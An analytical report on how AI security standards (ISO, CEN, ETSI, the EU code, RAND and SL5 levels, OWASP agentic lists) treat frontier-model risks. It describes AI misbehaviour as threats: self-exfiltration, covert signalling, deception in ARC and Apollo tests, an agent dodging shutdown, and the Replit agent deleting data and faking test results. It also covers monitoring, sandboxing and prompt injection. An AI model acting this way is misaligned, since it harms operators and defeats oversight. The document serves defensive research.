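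The European draft, prEN 18282, matters more because it could gain legal weight under the EU AI Act. The national bodies of 34 countries would also have to adopt the finished standard unchanged. In May 2026, CEN and CENELEC sent the draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), to their members for comment. It covers "high-risk" AI systems, the Act's term for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring or policing, though companies may also apply it to other systems. Frontier models come under a different part of the Act.

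The committee had little choice of subject. It wrote the draft at the European Commission's request, to support Article 15(5) of the Act, which requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter how they work. The article lists data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The draft's scope repeats that list almost word for word, and the chapter on measures has a section for each item. One subsection, about a page long, covers generative AI.

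The draft defines cybersecurity as making an AI system resilient against "malicious third parties" who exploit its vulnerabilities. That term covers foreign intelligence services, but neither the scope nor this definition distinguishes them from petty criminals. It does not cover a model that acts against its own operator. The committee apparently had an attacker in mind for "model flaws" too, since the introduction refers to the *exploitation* of such flaws and the corresponding tests are for "model or algorithm exploitation". On that reading, a model's tendency to pursue the wrong objective is not covered in itself, although it is a flaw in the ordinary sense.

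The draft also takes its definition of data poisoning, with small changes, from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090. Wording added early to one of these texts can therefore end up in the other.

### "Safety" becomes "security" in the UK code

Britain took a faster route through ETSI, a European standards body that grew out of telecommunications. In May 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) proposed a voluntary code of practice on AI security, which it would then take to ETSI. DSIT explained in its *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) that it chose ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. DSIT published the finished code in January 2025, and ETSI turned it into a technical specification by April and a full European Standard, EN 304 223, by December. National bodies had until September 30, 2026 to withdraw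 any conflicting national standards.

This was also the most open of the four processes. Anyone, including a safety organisation, could answer DSIT's consultation without a committee seat or a liaison, and 123 people and organisations did. Among them were BCS, a professional body for people who work in IT, and techUK, a trade association with more than 1,000 member companies. Penketh's *Cyber Security of AI Call for views* (2024) records that BCS had also joined a round table that DSIT organised.

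Frontier AI was explicitly in scope, but DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* limited the work to security risks *to* AI, leaving out "wider issues such as safety" and the security risks that stem from AI. This excludes the risk that a model helps somebody build a weapon, and leaves little room for the risk that a model escapes its operator's control.

Half of the 100 respondents to the relevant question thought something was missing from the code. Many of their suggestions concerned ethics, bias or safety, and DSIT declined these as out of scope. It also replaced "safety" with "security" in a provision about matching a system's use to the sensitivity of its training data. In another question, DSIT asked about further risks, "such as those linked to Frontier AI". Respondents often raised frontier AI, and DSIT used the replies to improve the code's introduction, but it judged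 quite a few of the risks out of scope.

DSIT knew about catastrophic risk. The same response describes how the AI Safety Institute, then part of the department, studied catastrophic risks and the ability of AI systems to evade human oversight. It also repeats the government's promise of binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Civil servants had assigned catastrophic risk to a different team from the one that wrote the security code.

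The consultation produced a provision on model weights. ETSI's version, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), requires developers to put "proportionate protections" in place where training data or weights could be confidential. DSIT did not name anyone who had asked for this. A safety group may have, but any company with a valuable model had the same interest. The provision does not mention state attackers or what a thief might do with the weights, so it addresses a conventional threat. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* describes a separate programme of planned research on "cutting-edge methods" of protecting the weights of advanced models.

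Several of the other requirements would also be useful against a disobedient model. An AI system may have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. Operators should analyse their logs for unexpected behaviour, which ETSI says could result from data drift or data poisoning, for example. They should also monitor the model's internal states where this would help against security threats. ETSI lists OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy on catastrophic risks from frontier models, among the references for its principle on secure design, but none of the thirteen principles includes that policy's concern with mass casualties or loss of control.

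### The OWASP AI Exchange

One group of volunteers says it got its text into the ISO and European drafts. Van der Veer founded the OWASP AI Exchange, a free online guide to AI security that ran to 383 pages by 2026. OWASP's *AI Exchange Charter* states that the aim is "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards". In *OWASP's role in standardization*, van der Veer (2025) told OWASP's board that the Exchange had successfully contributed its security framework to both ISO/IEC 27090 and the AI Act standard. Van der Veer's slides from a year earlier describe Exchange content as "adopted verbatim" by the European committee.

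These claims come from van der Veer, who has the most reason to make them, and the ISO working papers that could confirm them are not public. They are still plausible. He worked on both ISO drafts and was elected co-editor of the European draft, according to Software Improvement Group's *Rob van der Veer*. The threats on his slides, such as evasion, model theft, membership inference and prompt injection, also appear in IsecT's description of 27090. That overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because security researchers commonly use the same terms and NIST's taxonomy covers many of the same attacks.

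The Exchange publishes its material free of copyright and requires no attribution. This probably helped, since a committee can copy a paragraph without negotiating a licence or crediting a rival organisation. But if a safety researcher had written a paragraph in the Exchange that ended up in an ISO standard, the standard would not show where the paragraph came from.

Joining the Exchange is much easier than joining a national delegation. Anyone can raise a question on GitHub or apply to become an author. OWASP credits 83 people from 25 countries with shaping the project, and thanks one of them for reviewing the AI Act standard in summer 2026, so people could still contribute through the Exchange while the European draft was out for comment. The process is slow, however. The European working group approved a version and sent it to the Commission and national governments in February 2025, and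 the formal enquiry began fifteen months later.

No AI safety organisation has a documented link to any of these four documents. ETSI's standard, DSIT's account of its consultation and the opening pages of the European draft do not name one as a contributor. The Exchange's leadership team comes from Software Improvement Group, Zenjin AI and the consultancy Accenture. But roughly 39 of the 123 responses to DSIT's consultation came from individuals it did not name, and ISO does not publish the names of the experts who draft its standards. Someone motivated by AI safety could therefore easily have taken part without being publicly identified. Safety groups that work on European AI standards, such as the French non-profit SaferAI, have been more visible in general risk management than in security.

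### A code that treats the model as an insider

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security is for the few companies whose models the AI Act classes as posing "systemic risk". Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act.

A signatory to the code must set a security goal specifying which attackers its defences should withstand. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company should expect given what its models can do. The code also lists safeguards for unreleased model weights, such as strict access limits, encryption and outside security reviews. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anybody can already download, because a thief would gain nothing by stealing it.

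The measures against insiders include background checks on staff who could reach the weights, but the code also treats the model itself as a possible insider. It covers sabotage by models and *self-exfiltration*, in which a model copies its own weights out of the company's systems. One recommended safeguard is to run models in sandboxes that would prevent self-exfiltration. This is a catastrophic-risk provision, since the AI system is the adversary. The code is less definite about state attackers, and leaves each company to work out whether it should expect them.

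| Document | Stage by October 2026 | Frontier models | State attackers | AI acting against its operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Published | Covered like any other AI | Not singled out | Not among the described threats |
| ISO/IEC 27091 | Final draft | No separate treatment in its scope | Outside its subject, privacy | Outside its subject, privacy |
| prEN 18282 | Draft, sent for comment in May 2026 | Not its main subject | Not singled out in its scope | Outside its definition of cybersecurity |
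| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published December 2025 | Covered like any other AI | Not mentioned | Only through general monitoring and permissions |
| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025 | Its main subject | Left to the company's security goal | Named, with safeguards |

The legislation explains much of the difference. Article 15(5) gave the standards committee a list of attacks by third parties. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 requires adequate security, and the Act's recitals mention problems of control and models that copy themselves. The readers also differ. The committee writes for organisations of every size, so it has good reason to leave out a rule against self-exfiltration, which would confuse a hospital that has bought a scheduling tool.

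However, NIST's misuse guidelines had shown that a mandate does not guarantee the result. Who wrote the European code probably mattered. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to draft it. Those working on safety and security included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned publicly about loss of control, and Markus Anderljung, a co-author of the 2022 call to work on standards. The chairs consulted companies, governments and civil society, but did not need two-thirds of a committee to accept each sentence.

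Their names on the chapter are a documented link between safety-motivated people and a provision that treats AI as an adversary. None of the four standards has such a link. The names don't show who proposed the line on self-exfiltration, and other drafters might well have written something similar, since the Act's recitals already mentioned self-replicating models.

The code may also be temporary, because Article 55 lets companies rely on it only until a harmonised European standard covers the same duties. CEN and CENELEC would presumably write that standard, and the clause on self-exfiltration would then need the approval of a committee much like the one that drafted prEN 18282.

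## A security standard written by safety researchers: from RAND's levels to SL5, 2024 to 2026

The European code left each company to judge whether states would try to steal its models. RAND (2024), the report on model weights that NIST cited in both drafts of its misuse guidelines, had already set out a scale that could help with that judgement. In March 2026, a group worried about advanced AI turned the scale's top level into a draft security standard. The group wrote the draft itself, so it didn't need to persuade a committee or a government agency, but it also lacked their authority.

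### RAND's five levels

RAND's report deals only with the theft, copying or imitation of a frontier model's weights. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. But running a stolen copy costs an estimated half a cent or less for 750 words of text. A thief can also use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

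RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. They listed 38 ways to get at the weights, from guessed passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and experts rated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. RAND generally assigned each safeguard to the lowest security level whose attacker could carry out the attack it blocks. Eight of the 38 methods are probably too hard for the three weakest classes but feasible for the stronger ones. A company that planned only for criminals and disloyal staff could easily overlook them.

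Each level includes the safeguards of the levels below it.

| Level | Attack it should stop | Typical attackers | Examples of added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professional attacks | Skilled individuals, or capable groups making little effort | Weights only on servers, mandatory outside reviews |
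| SL3 | Organised crime and insiders | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A handful of operations by those states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

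The difference between SL4 and SL5 is mostly how much a state cares about the target. According to RAND, the most capable states can mount more than 100 SL4-level operations a year but reserve SL5-level operations for a few priorities. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) puts an SL5 attacker's resources at the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge. They could spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation, using infrastructure and access the state had built up over decades. For comparison, RAND quotes an estimate of $400 million to $800 million for North Korea's investment in all its cyber operations.

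RAND is also more cautious about SL5 than about the other levels. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attacker in question, but one at SL5 could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most such attacks.

The report came from RAND's Meselson Center, which works on preventing and limiting large-scale catastrophes, so it counts as the work of a safety-motivated organisation. RAND thanks the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving for their contributions, along with Jade Leung, who co-wrote the 2022 call to work on standards, but doesn't link any of them to a particular safeguard. It also warns that the experts did not all support every recommendation.

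### Who wrote the SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force began in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit that commented on NIST's misuse guidelines the same month. Lisa Thiergart, the Task Force's senior director, and Philip Reiner, the Institute's chief executive, lead the project and wrote the standard with four members of its team.

The SL5 Task Force argued in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that a safe future depends on strong security and containment for frontier AI. It also mentioned predictions that AI could approach human-level general intelligence within one to three years, with superintelligence soon after. The Task Force is therefore motivated by safety, though not purely. It also appealed to US national security and competitiveness, which might attract people who have never worried about a model escaping human control.

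Most of the people the Task Force worked with come from security. By 2026 it had a technical track of about 100 people, including security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators, and an executive track of security leaders who advised on direction. The standard's provisional acknowledgements name 19 people. Four work at Anthropic, including Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer. The others include Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer; Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency; Phil Venables, who helped announce CoSAI while at Google; and David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad. Thiergart and colleagues note that the list does not imply endorsement.

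This is therefore only partly a standard by safety researchers. People with a stated safety motive chose the goal and wrote the text, but security professionals supplied much of the expertise, and some of them have a commercial interest in strict security requirements. Irregular, a security firm, could gain business if AI companies tried to reach the higher levels. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, it presents its chief executive, Dan Lahav, as a co-author of the RAND report, and two other people from the company appear in the standard's acknowledgements. The Task Force names no funder in either the standard or its description of itself.

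### Why the standard starts with buildings, chips and staff

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the standard as an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of controls. They chose 43 controls from ten families, such as access control and personnel security. Under each control they reproduce NIST's wording and then add guidance for SL5. Organisations that already use NIST's catalogue can therefore adopt the standard more easily and see exactly what is new. In ten of the 43 controls, the new guidance is mostly an instruction to apply NIST's existing advice on supply chains, so the Task Force had to invent less than the total suggests.

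The overlay is also incomplete. The full version would start from Impact Level 6, a demanding baseline from the US defence department. Version 0.1 covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as putting up shielded buildings and training a workforce of vetted staff. AI chips take even longer, because the manufacturer has to include security features in the design before production begins. The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

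Some of the building requirements have no direct equivalent in SP 800-53, so the authors took them from the rules for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle secrets. Windows and wireless devices are forbidden, and shielding must stop radio signals from leaking out.

The standard is mainly intended for an AI company close to fully automating its own research. It assumes that such a company will earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. This assumption makes the standard more practical, because a company that keeps its best model for its own researchers can disconnect it from the internet. RAND had assumed that frontier models must be available online, and concluded that more research was needed before a company could serve customers from a model secured to SL5.

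Besides weights, the standard protects research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, inputs that an attacker could poison, and outputs that an attacker could use to train an imitation.

The threat model also includes misaligned models that sabotage research or copy themselves out, and treats them as a form of insider threat. Version 0.1 contains no safeguards specific to misaligned AI, on the grounds that defences against states largely cover it. The guidance on buying equipment comes close to an exception. It requires shielded racks for computers that process protected models, partly because an advanced model might vary the computer's electromagnetic emissions to communicate secretly. The standard would count as a catastrophic-risk provision even without these passages, because it requires protection of frontier models against the most capable states.

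### The limit on outgoing data

Under the standard, a company runs its protected models inside *Weight Enclaves*, isolated parts of a network that has no outside connection. Each enclave occupies a single building. Researchers elsewhere on the network can send requests to a model and receive its answers, but can't open the files that contain its weights.

NIST's control SC-7(10), Prevent Exfiltration, covers the case where an intruder gets into an enclave anyway. NIST requires only that an organisation prevent information from leaking out and test whether leaks are possible. Thiergart and colleagues add a physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclave. Hardware enforces the limit, so it still works even if the intruder takes over the software and nobody notices.

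The time needed to steal a file is its size divided by the speed of the connection:

T = 8S ÷ B

Here S is the file's size in bytes, B is the limit in bits per second, and the 8 converts bytes to bits. A terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits. At 1 megabit per second, copying them out takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, which gives a security team many chances to notice. At 1 gigabit per second, it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, so a thief could finish overnight.

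Ordinary text answers fit through a narrow connection. At about six bytes per English word, a connection of 1 megabit per second can carry roughly 20,000 words every second. That would be plenty for a team of human researchers, though perhaps not for thousands of AI agents writing code around the clock. The paper suggests saving capacity by sending out only the model's conclusions, without its intermediate reasoning.

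The calculation assumes that the weights are much larger than the data that has to leave. If a thief can halve the file by storing each weight less precisely, the theft takes half as long. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and require other controls where it fails. They set no figure for the limit, leaving each organisation to choose one that suits the size of its models and the attackers it expects. They list the appropriate threshold as an open question.

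The same limit makes it hard to train one model across several sites. The sites must exchange adjustments to the weights, which can take up about as much space as the weights. Sending a terabyte of adjustments once a day would require about 93 megabits per second, and a limit high enough to allow that would also let a thief take a terabyte of weights in a day. The standard therefore requires companies to move anything larger than the limit allows on encrypted physical media, and it acknowledges that this may make distributed training infeasible.

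### Who may enter, and what the chip must refuse

The control on unescorted access, PE-2(3), limits who can enter the rooms that house the network. NIST lets an organisation choose the qualification, such as a security clearance. The Task Force requires the highest of five "sensitivity levels" it defined for private companies. It also requires at least two authorised people to be present at all times. Everyone else, including repair technicians, needs a continuous escort from somebody at the highest level. A bribed employee therefore could not carry out a theft unless a second person failed to notice or took part.

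To reach the highest level, an employee fills in a private version of the US government's background questionnaire. The employee and their references are also interviewed, and the company repeats the screening every 13 months. It can use only sources lawfully open to private employers, and the authors doubt that this is enough against a foreign intelligence service. They suggest that companies may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers.

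In an ordinary server, a general-purpose host computer controls the AI chips, so an attacker who takes over the host may be able to read the model's weights from the chips' memory. The Task Force's SC-49 requires the AI chip to block the host from its sensitive memory, in a way the host cannot override even with administrator rights. Under a related requirement for data in transit, weights must reach the chip encrypted. The chip decrypts them internally and encrypts them again before the host can regain access.

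Chips on the market don't fully provide this. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation relies on a protected area of the host's processor, and commercial chipmakers exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Even full isolation would not be sufficient, since an attacker might combine several permitted operations to leak data that none would leak alone. To prevent this, the chip could accept only an approved sequence of operations. Alternatively, the company could bundle operations into larger units that it has checked in advance, which is more complicated for the company but doesn't depend on the chipmaker.

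### NIST's format without NIST's authority

The SL5 standard is an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53, and anyone can write such an overlay. It resembles a government document because it reproduces NIST's text and control numbers, but NIST did not write or issue it, and no federal agency has to follow it. NIST's own overlays for AI are a separate project.

Written requirements also do little unless somebody enforces them. In a separate study of security rules in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, RAND found that a working regime needs four elements: capable institutions, security requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement. The Task Force has provided the requirements. A company's own chief security officer or site manager checks its facilities, and the Task Force questions whether this gives meaningful assurance. The company also decides which of its models are capable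 enough to need SL5, so it could endorse the standard and then conclude that none of its models qualify.

Thiergart and colleagues report no adoption by NIST, an AI company, a cloud provider, an insurer or a legislature. They invite AI companies, agencies and data centre operators to try the standard and send comments. Version 0.1 would be hard to adopt as it stands, because most of the controls for SL5 are still missing. The web edition, the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), lists its latest update as June 4, 2026 and still has 43 controls.

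The standard meets all three conditions for a provision that safety researchers have won, but no standards body had to agree to it. It shows that safety researchers can write detailed controls in a form that security engineers recognise, which Ee and colleagues at IAPS wanted for frontier AI in 2023. It doesn't show that they can get such controls into a NIST or ISO publication.

RAND's levels could enter practice more easily through AI companies' own safety policies, because a company can write "SL3" into its policy without waiting for a standards body. Policies like those Anthropic and OpenAI had published often defined a level of protection by the attacker it should withstand, but according to RAND they lacked concrete plans for achieving it. RAND designed its levels as a rough blueprint to fit these policies. But it called its lists of safeguards "neither a complete standard nor a compliance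 regime", so a company that names a level has not necessarily committed to every safeguard on the list.

It is hard to judge from outside which levels the companies have reached. In *Security*, a talk at an event of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Thiergart said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which RAND rules out from SL2 upwards. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, however, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) thought that most frontier developers might already be taking the measures at the lower levels of a related scale.

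### Cost, research speed and feasibility

The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about safeguards that would slow down research. Some insisted that a company can't secure its weights unless it restricts access to the low tens of people, while others called this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Some thought limits on outgoing data would be very effective without disrupting legitimate work much, while others expected them to do serious harm without stopping anyone. On access, RAND proposed building better interfaces so that many people can use a model without being able to copy it.

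The Task Force tries to preserve research speed by dividing work between the enclaves and the rest of the network. Inside the enclaves, only tested and signed code may run, and nobody may write and run code interactively. Elsewhere, researchers and AI models can run experiments that have not gone through full human review, in confined environments with few privileges. This is a reasonable compromise for much of a company's research, but it slows some safety research. Mechanistic interpretability, which examines a model's internal workings to understand its behaviour, needs direct access to the weights, so it has to take place inside an enclave. A researcher who wants to test a quick idea about whether a model is deceptive would first have to get the code approved.

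Thiergart and colleagues give no price for any of this. They answer worries about cost by saying that a company can prepare now and decide later. That postpones the disruption to daily work, but not the spending on buildings and chips, which has to come first. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, lead author of RAND's report, proposes a national effort to reach SL5. Nevo also expects AI to make attackers with fewer resources more dangerous, in which case security that stops them today may not stop them later.

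Even SL5's supporters aren't sure it can be achieved. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving it was "currently not possible" and would probably take help from the national security community. Some of its experts believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation, while others thought the SL3 safeguards would be enough against anyone. The SL5 standard still leaves open whether private vetting is good enough, whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned data, and whether long-distance connections can be made safe from states.

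RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a facility that companies could build today, with proven technology, for the narrower task of running finished models. It would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, which may suit a military or emergency service. A research laboratory would find it much harder to work there because it changes its software every day.

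A thief might steal research methods instead of the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Somebody who learns the newest methods could therefore save years of work. These methods are short enough to explain in a conversation, and a one-megabyte document describing them would pass through a limit of 1 megabit per second on outgoing data in eight seconds. The Task Force lists this research among the assets to protect, but the cap barely protects it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing knowledge among staff so that few people know a whole method. They expect this to interfere with daily work more than protecting weights does.

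The schedule may be the hardest problem. The Task Force aims for SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but the standard cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. The Task Force thinks that, on the current path, AI companies will probably automate their research before they reach SL5. A company that waited until then to order chips and shielded buildings would have to keep its most valuable model on ordinary chips in ordinary buildings for years.

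## OWASP's lists for AI agents and the return of misalignment, 2025 to 2026

Unlike the SL5 Task Force, which had no committee to persuade, OWASP has to satisfy a large group of volunteers, most of them from security companies. But its guidance also reaches ordinary software developers. The volunteers dropped the alignment entry from their first list for language models in 2023. In 2025 they were writing about misalignment again, in guidance on AI agents.

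OWASP had already covered excessive agency but felt that agents needed deeper treatment, according to Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. It began publishing guidance on agents in February 2025, including a taxonomy of threats. In December it released a shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, and a minor update of the taxonomy.

### Misaligned and deceptive behaviour in the taxonomy

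OWASP's updated taxonomy, *Agentic AI* (2025), contains 17 threats, most of which need an attacker. In one example of memory poisoning, an attacker repeats a false pricing rule to a travel-booking agent until the agent registers chartered flights as free.

Threat seven, "Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors", covers agents that develop misaligned strategies "without direct malicious input", which OWASP says can lead to "unintended or catastrophic outcomes". OWASP distinguishes this from hallucination, in which a model makes things up, because it attributes the behaviour to advanced reasoning rather than random error. The entry is a catastrophic-risk provision because it treats the AI system itself as a possible adversary.

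Some of the recommended safeguards, such as having a person confirm high-risk actions, are familiar from Excessive Agency. OWASP also recommends tests for deception, which it had not done under Excessive Agency in 2023. It advises developers to check whether an agent behaves consistently, use other models to verify its statements, and have red teams compare its outputs with the reasoning they would expect. However, OWASP sets no procedure or pass mark for these tests, so an auditor would struggle to check them. It concedes that the threat "is at an early stage".

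OWASP is also inconsistent about whether an attacker is involved. A longer description in the same taxonomy begins with attackers who exploit prompt injection, or an AI system's tendency to get around constraints. The worked examples vary too:

- In a smart home, a security agent approves suspicious requests because it puts the user's convenience first. Nobody has attacked it.
- In an office, an attacker instructs an assistant to steal data while it gives the user a normal summary of their email.
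- In an expenses department, an attacker takes advantage of an agent that values speed over security checks, and gets fraudulent claims approved.

Alignment researchers would recognise the smart home agent's problem as one they study. The office assistant is a hijacked tool that also misleads its user. The expenses agent has a badly chosen goal, and a criminal has noticed it. Many companies may first encounter misalignment in this form.

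### The research behind the scenarios

Two of the five scenarios OWASP uses to illustrate threat seven closely match experiments by AI safety organisations. In one, an agent hires a person to solve a CAPTCHA and claims to have a vision impairment. The Alignment Research Center reported this behaviour from its tests of GPT-4 in 2023. In the other, an agent learns of a planned merger and illegally trades on the information. Apollo Research published an experiment in 2023 in which GPT-4, playing a stock trader, acted on a tip about a merger and hid its reasons from a simulated manager. OWASP names neither organisation in the scenarios, and its volunteers may have read about the experiments in the press, but the experiments are very probably the original sources.

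The remaining scenarios are less well supported. In one, an agent breaks trading rules to meet a profit target, or orders restricted materials. In another, an agent manipulates its own availability targets to avoid being shut down. In the last, a military drone "reportedly" treated an operator's abort command as an obstacle and went on to kill. The US Air Force officer who told the drone story in 2023 later said he was describing a thought experiment, so the story is not evidence of what an AI system did.

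For further reading on deception, OWASP recommends a blog post from the United Nations University. It also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have published work in this area, but doesn't name a study. In its advice on helping people review agents' decisions, OWASP links to a 2024 review by Bereska and Gavves of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety. This is a clear case of OWASP using safety research, although it supports only the modest recommendation that reviewers should receive short explanations of what the AI decided.

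### The ten entries of December 2025

For the Top 10, OWASP cut the material down to entries a busy developer could remember. Sotiropoulos and colleagues linked several of them to known incidents or demonstrated attacks.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Case named by OWASP |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden instructions redirect the agent | EchoLeak, a data leak from an office assistant |
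| 2. Tool Misuse | The agent uses legitimate tools destructively | Amazon Q, a coding assistant |
| 3. Identity & Privilege Abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent exceed its intended scope | None |
| 4. Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Somebody tampers with components the agent loads as it runs | An exploit of GitHub's connector for agents |
| 5. Unexpected Code Execution | Ordinary language leads the agent to run harmful code | AutoGPT, an early agent |
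| 6. Memory & Context Poisoning | False memories change the agent's later behaviour | An attack on Google's Gemini |
| 7. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages misdirect groups of agents | None |
| 8. Cascading Failures | A false signal spreads and grows through automated systems | None |
| 9. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Confident explanations persuade people to approve harmful actions | None |
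| 10. Rogue Agents | The agent shows misalignment, concealment or self-directed action | Replit, a coding agent |

The first nine are conventional application threats, though a disobedient agent could also exploit people's trust in it. In its press release, OWASP (2025) highlighted hijacking, tool misuse and privilege abuse, which it said show how attackers can subvert agents. It did not highlight misalignment.

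### Rogue Agents

In the taxonomy, "rogue agents" are only those that an adversary has planted in a group of agents or taken over. The tenth entry covers more. According to *OWASP ASI10*, a summary by the agent security company PointGuard AI, it concerns the loss of "behavioral integrity" once an agent has begun to diverge from its purpose. An attack may have started the divergence, but OWASP covers the attack itself under other entries, such as Agent Goal Hijack.

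Snyk explains that rogue agents need separate treatment because each of their actions can look reasonable, and the harm appears only in the pattern. A rule that examines one action at a time will therefore miss it. OWASP had left this problem open in 2023.

The examples that PointGuard AI and Aikido, another security company, take from the entry have different causes:

| What the agent does | What could have started it |
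|---|---|
| Keeps sending out stolen data after reading one malicious instruction | An attacker |
| Takes over a trusted workflow and redirects it | An attacker, or the agent's own drift |
| Appears compliant while pursuing a hidden objective | Either |
| Colludes with other agents or copies itself | Either |
| Deletes backups because its task is to reduce costs | A badly specified goal |

The agent that deletes backups is an example of reward hacking. It does well on the measure it was given by cutting storage costs, but the company loses its data. OWASP uses the phrase "goal drift and scheming" for agents with hidden objectives. In safety research, scheming usually means that a model deliberately behaves well to avoid correction, so the entry covers one of the field's central concerns. It therefore counts as a catastrophic-risk provision, for the same reason as threat seven in the taxonomy.

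Readers have interpreted the entry differently. Tenable (2025) describes rogue agents as *compromised* agents that exhibit misalignment or take self-directed actions. Keren Katz, who co-led the list, works at Tenable, so unfamiliarity with the project doesn't explain this narrow reading. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* refers to "compromised or misaligned agents". Straiker, a security company with a contributor to the list, doesn't mention attackers and describes agents that "optimize themselves into harmful behavior". A company that follows Tenable's wording will look for an intruder, whereas one that follows Straiker's would examine the goal it gave the agent.

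Aikido lists sandboxing, monitoring and kill switches among the safeguards. It also reports that OWASP introduced a principle of "least agency", which gives an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. The taxonomy has more practical detail on handling an agent that a monitoring system has flagged as rogue. The operator should isolate the agent along with its memory and message history, cut its network access, and reduce its permissions until somebody has reviewed the case. The operator should also watch for blocked agents trying to rejoin under another identity, a precaution that would make little sense if the agent were simply malfunctioning.

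These safeguards work best if the agent behaved properly at first, because a monitor can then compare its current behaviour with its past behaviour. But a model that learned the wrong objective in training has no earlier good behaviour for comparison, and a scheming model would show few signs of a problem. Isolation and limited permissions would still reduce the damage in both cases. Finding the problem beforehand would require testing the model itself, which most companies that rent a model are poorly placed to do.

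### Who took part

The taxonomy credits 39 contributors and seven reviewers. OWASP gives affiliations for 32 of the contributors. None of these is with an AI safety organisation, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is listed. The 32 work for security companies such as Zenity, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, large technology firms such as SAP, Meta and IBM, and businesses that use AI, including two banks and the hotel company Hilton.

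The reviewers included Apostol Vassilev, who leads work on adversarial AI at NIST, and Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Both also joined the review board for the Top 10. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name nine other members of that board, including Josh Collier from the Turing Institute, two leaders of Microsoft's AI red team, and staff from Cisco, Oracle, AWS and Zenity. OWASP says the European Commission also had a representative. None of the named reviewers came from the institutes that the British and American governments had set up to study the safety of advanced AI.

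John Sotiropoulos, who chaired the list, was OWASP's lead in the US AI Safety Institute's consortium, according to *Agentic Security*, his slides for a NIST event (Sotiropoulos, 2026). He also wrote the implementation guide for Britain's code of practice on AI security. He would have had opportunities to hear safety researchers' concerns, but he presents himself as a practitioner who has protected government, health and financial projects. His stated reasons for the work don't mention catastrophic risk.

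These are only some of the people involved. OWASP counted more than 100 contributors to the Top 10, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues mention thousands of comments before the final version. A safety researcher could have written some of those comments. OWASP also appointed leads for individual entries. Straiker, for example, names Kayla Underkoffler of Zenity as the lead for Agent Goal Hijack. Whoever led the tenth entry is most likely to know where "scheming" came from.

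### Participants, research or incidents

In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, a software development tools company, deleted a user's live database and also produced false test results. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* describes the deletion as the destruction of production data without an attacker, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues chose the incident as their example of a rogue agent.

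But OWASP seems to have included misalignment in the taxonomy before then. Tech Jacks Solutions reproduces an older version with 15 threats, which already lists "Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors" as number seven. If this is the version OWASP first published in February 2025, the Replit failure can't explain why OWASP's volunteers took up misalignment, though it may well explain why misalignment made the Top 10. An entry didn't strictly need an incident to make that list, since Sotiropoulos and colleagues name no case for four of the others.

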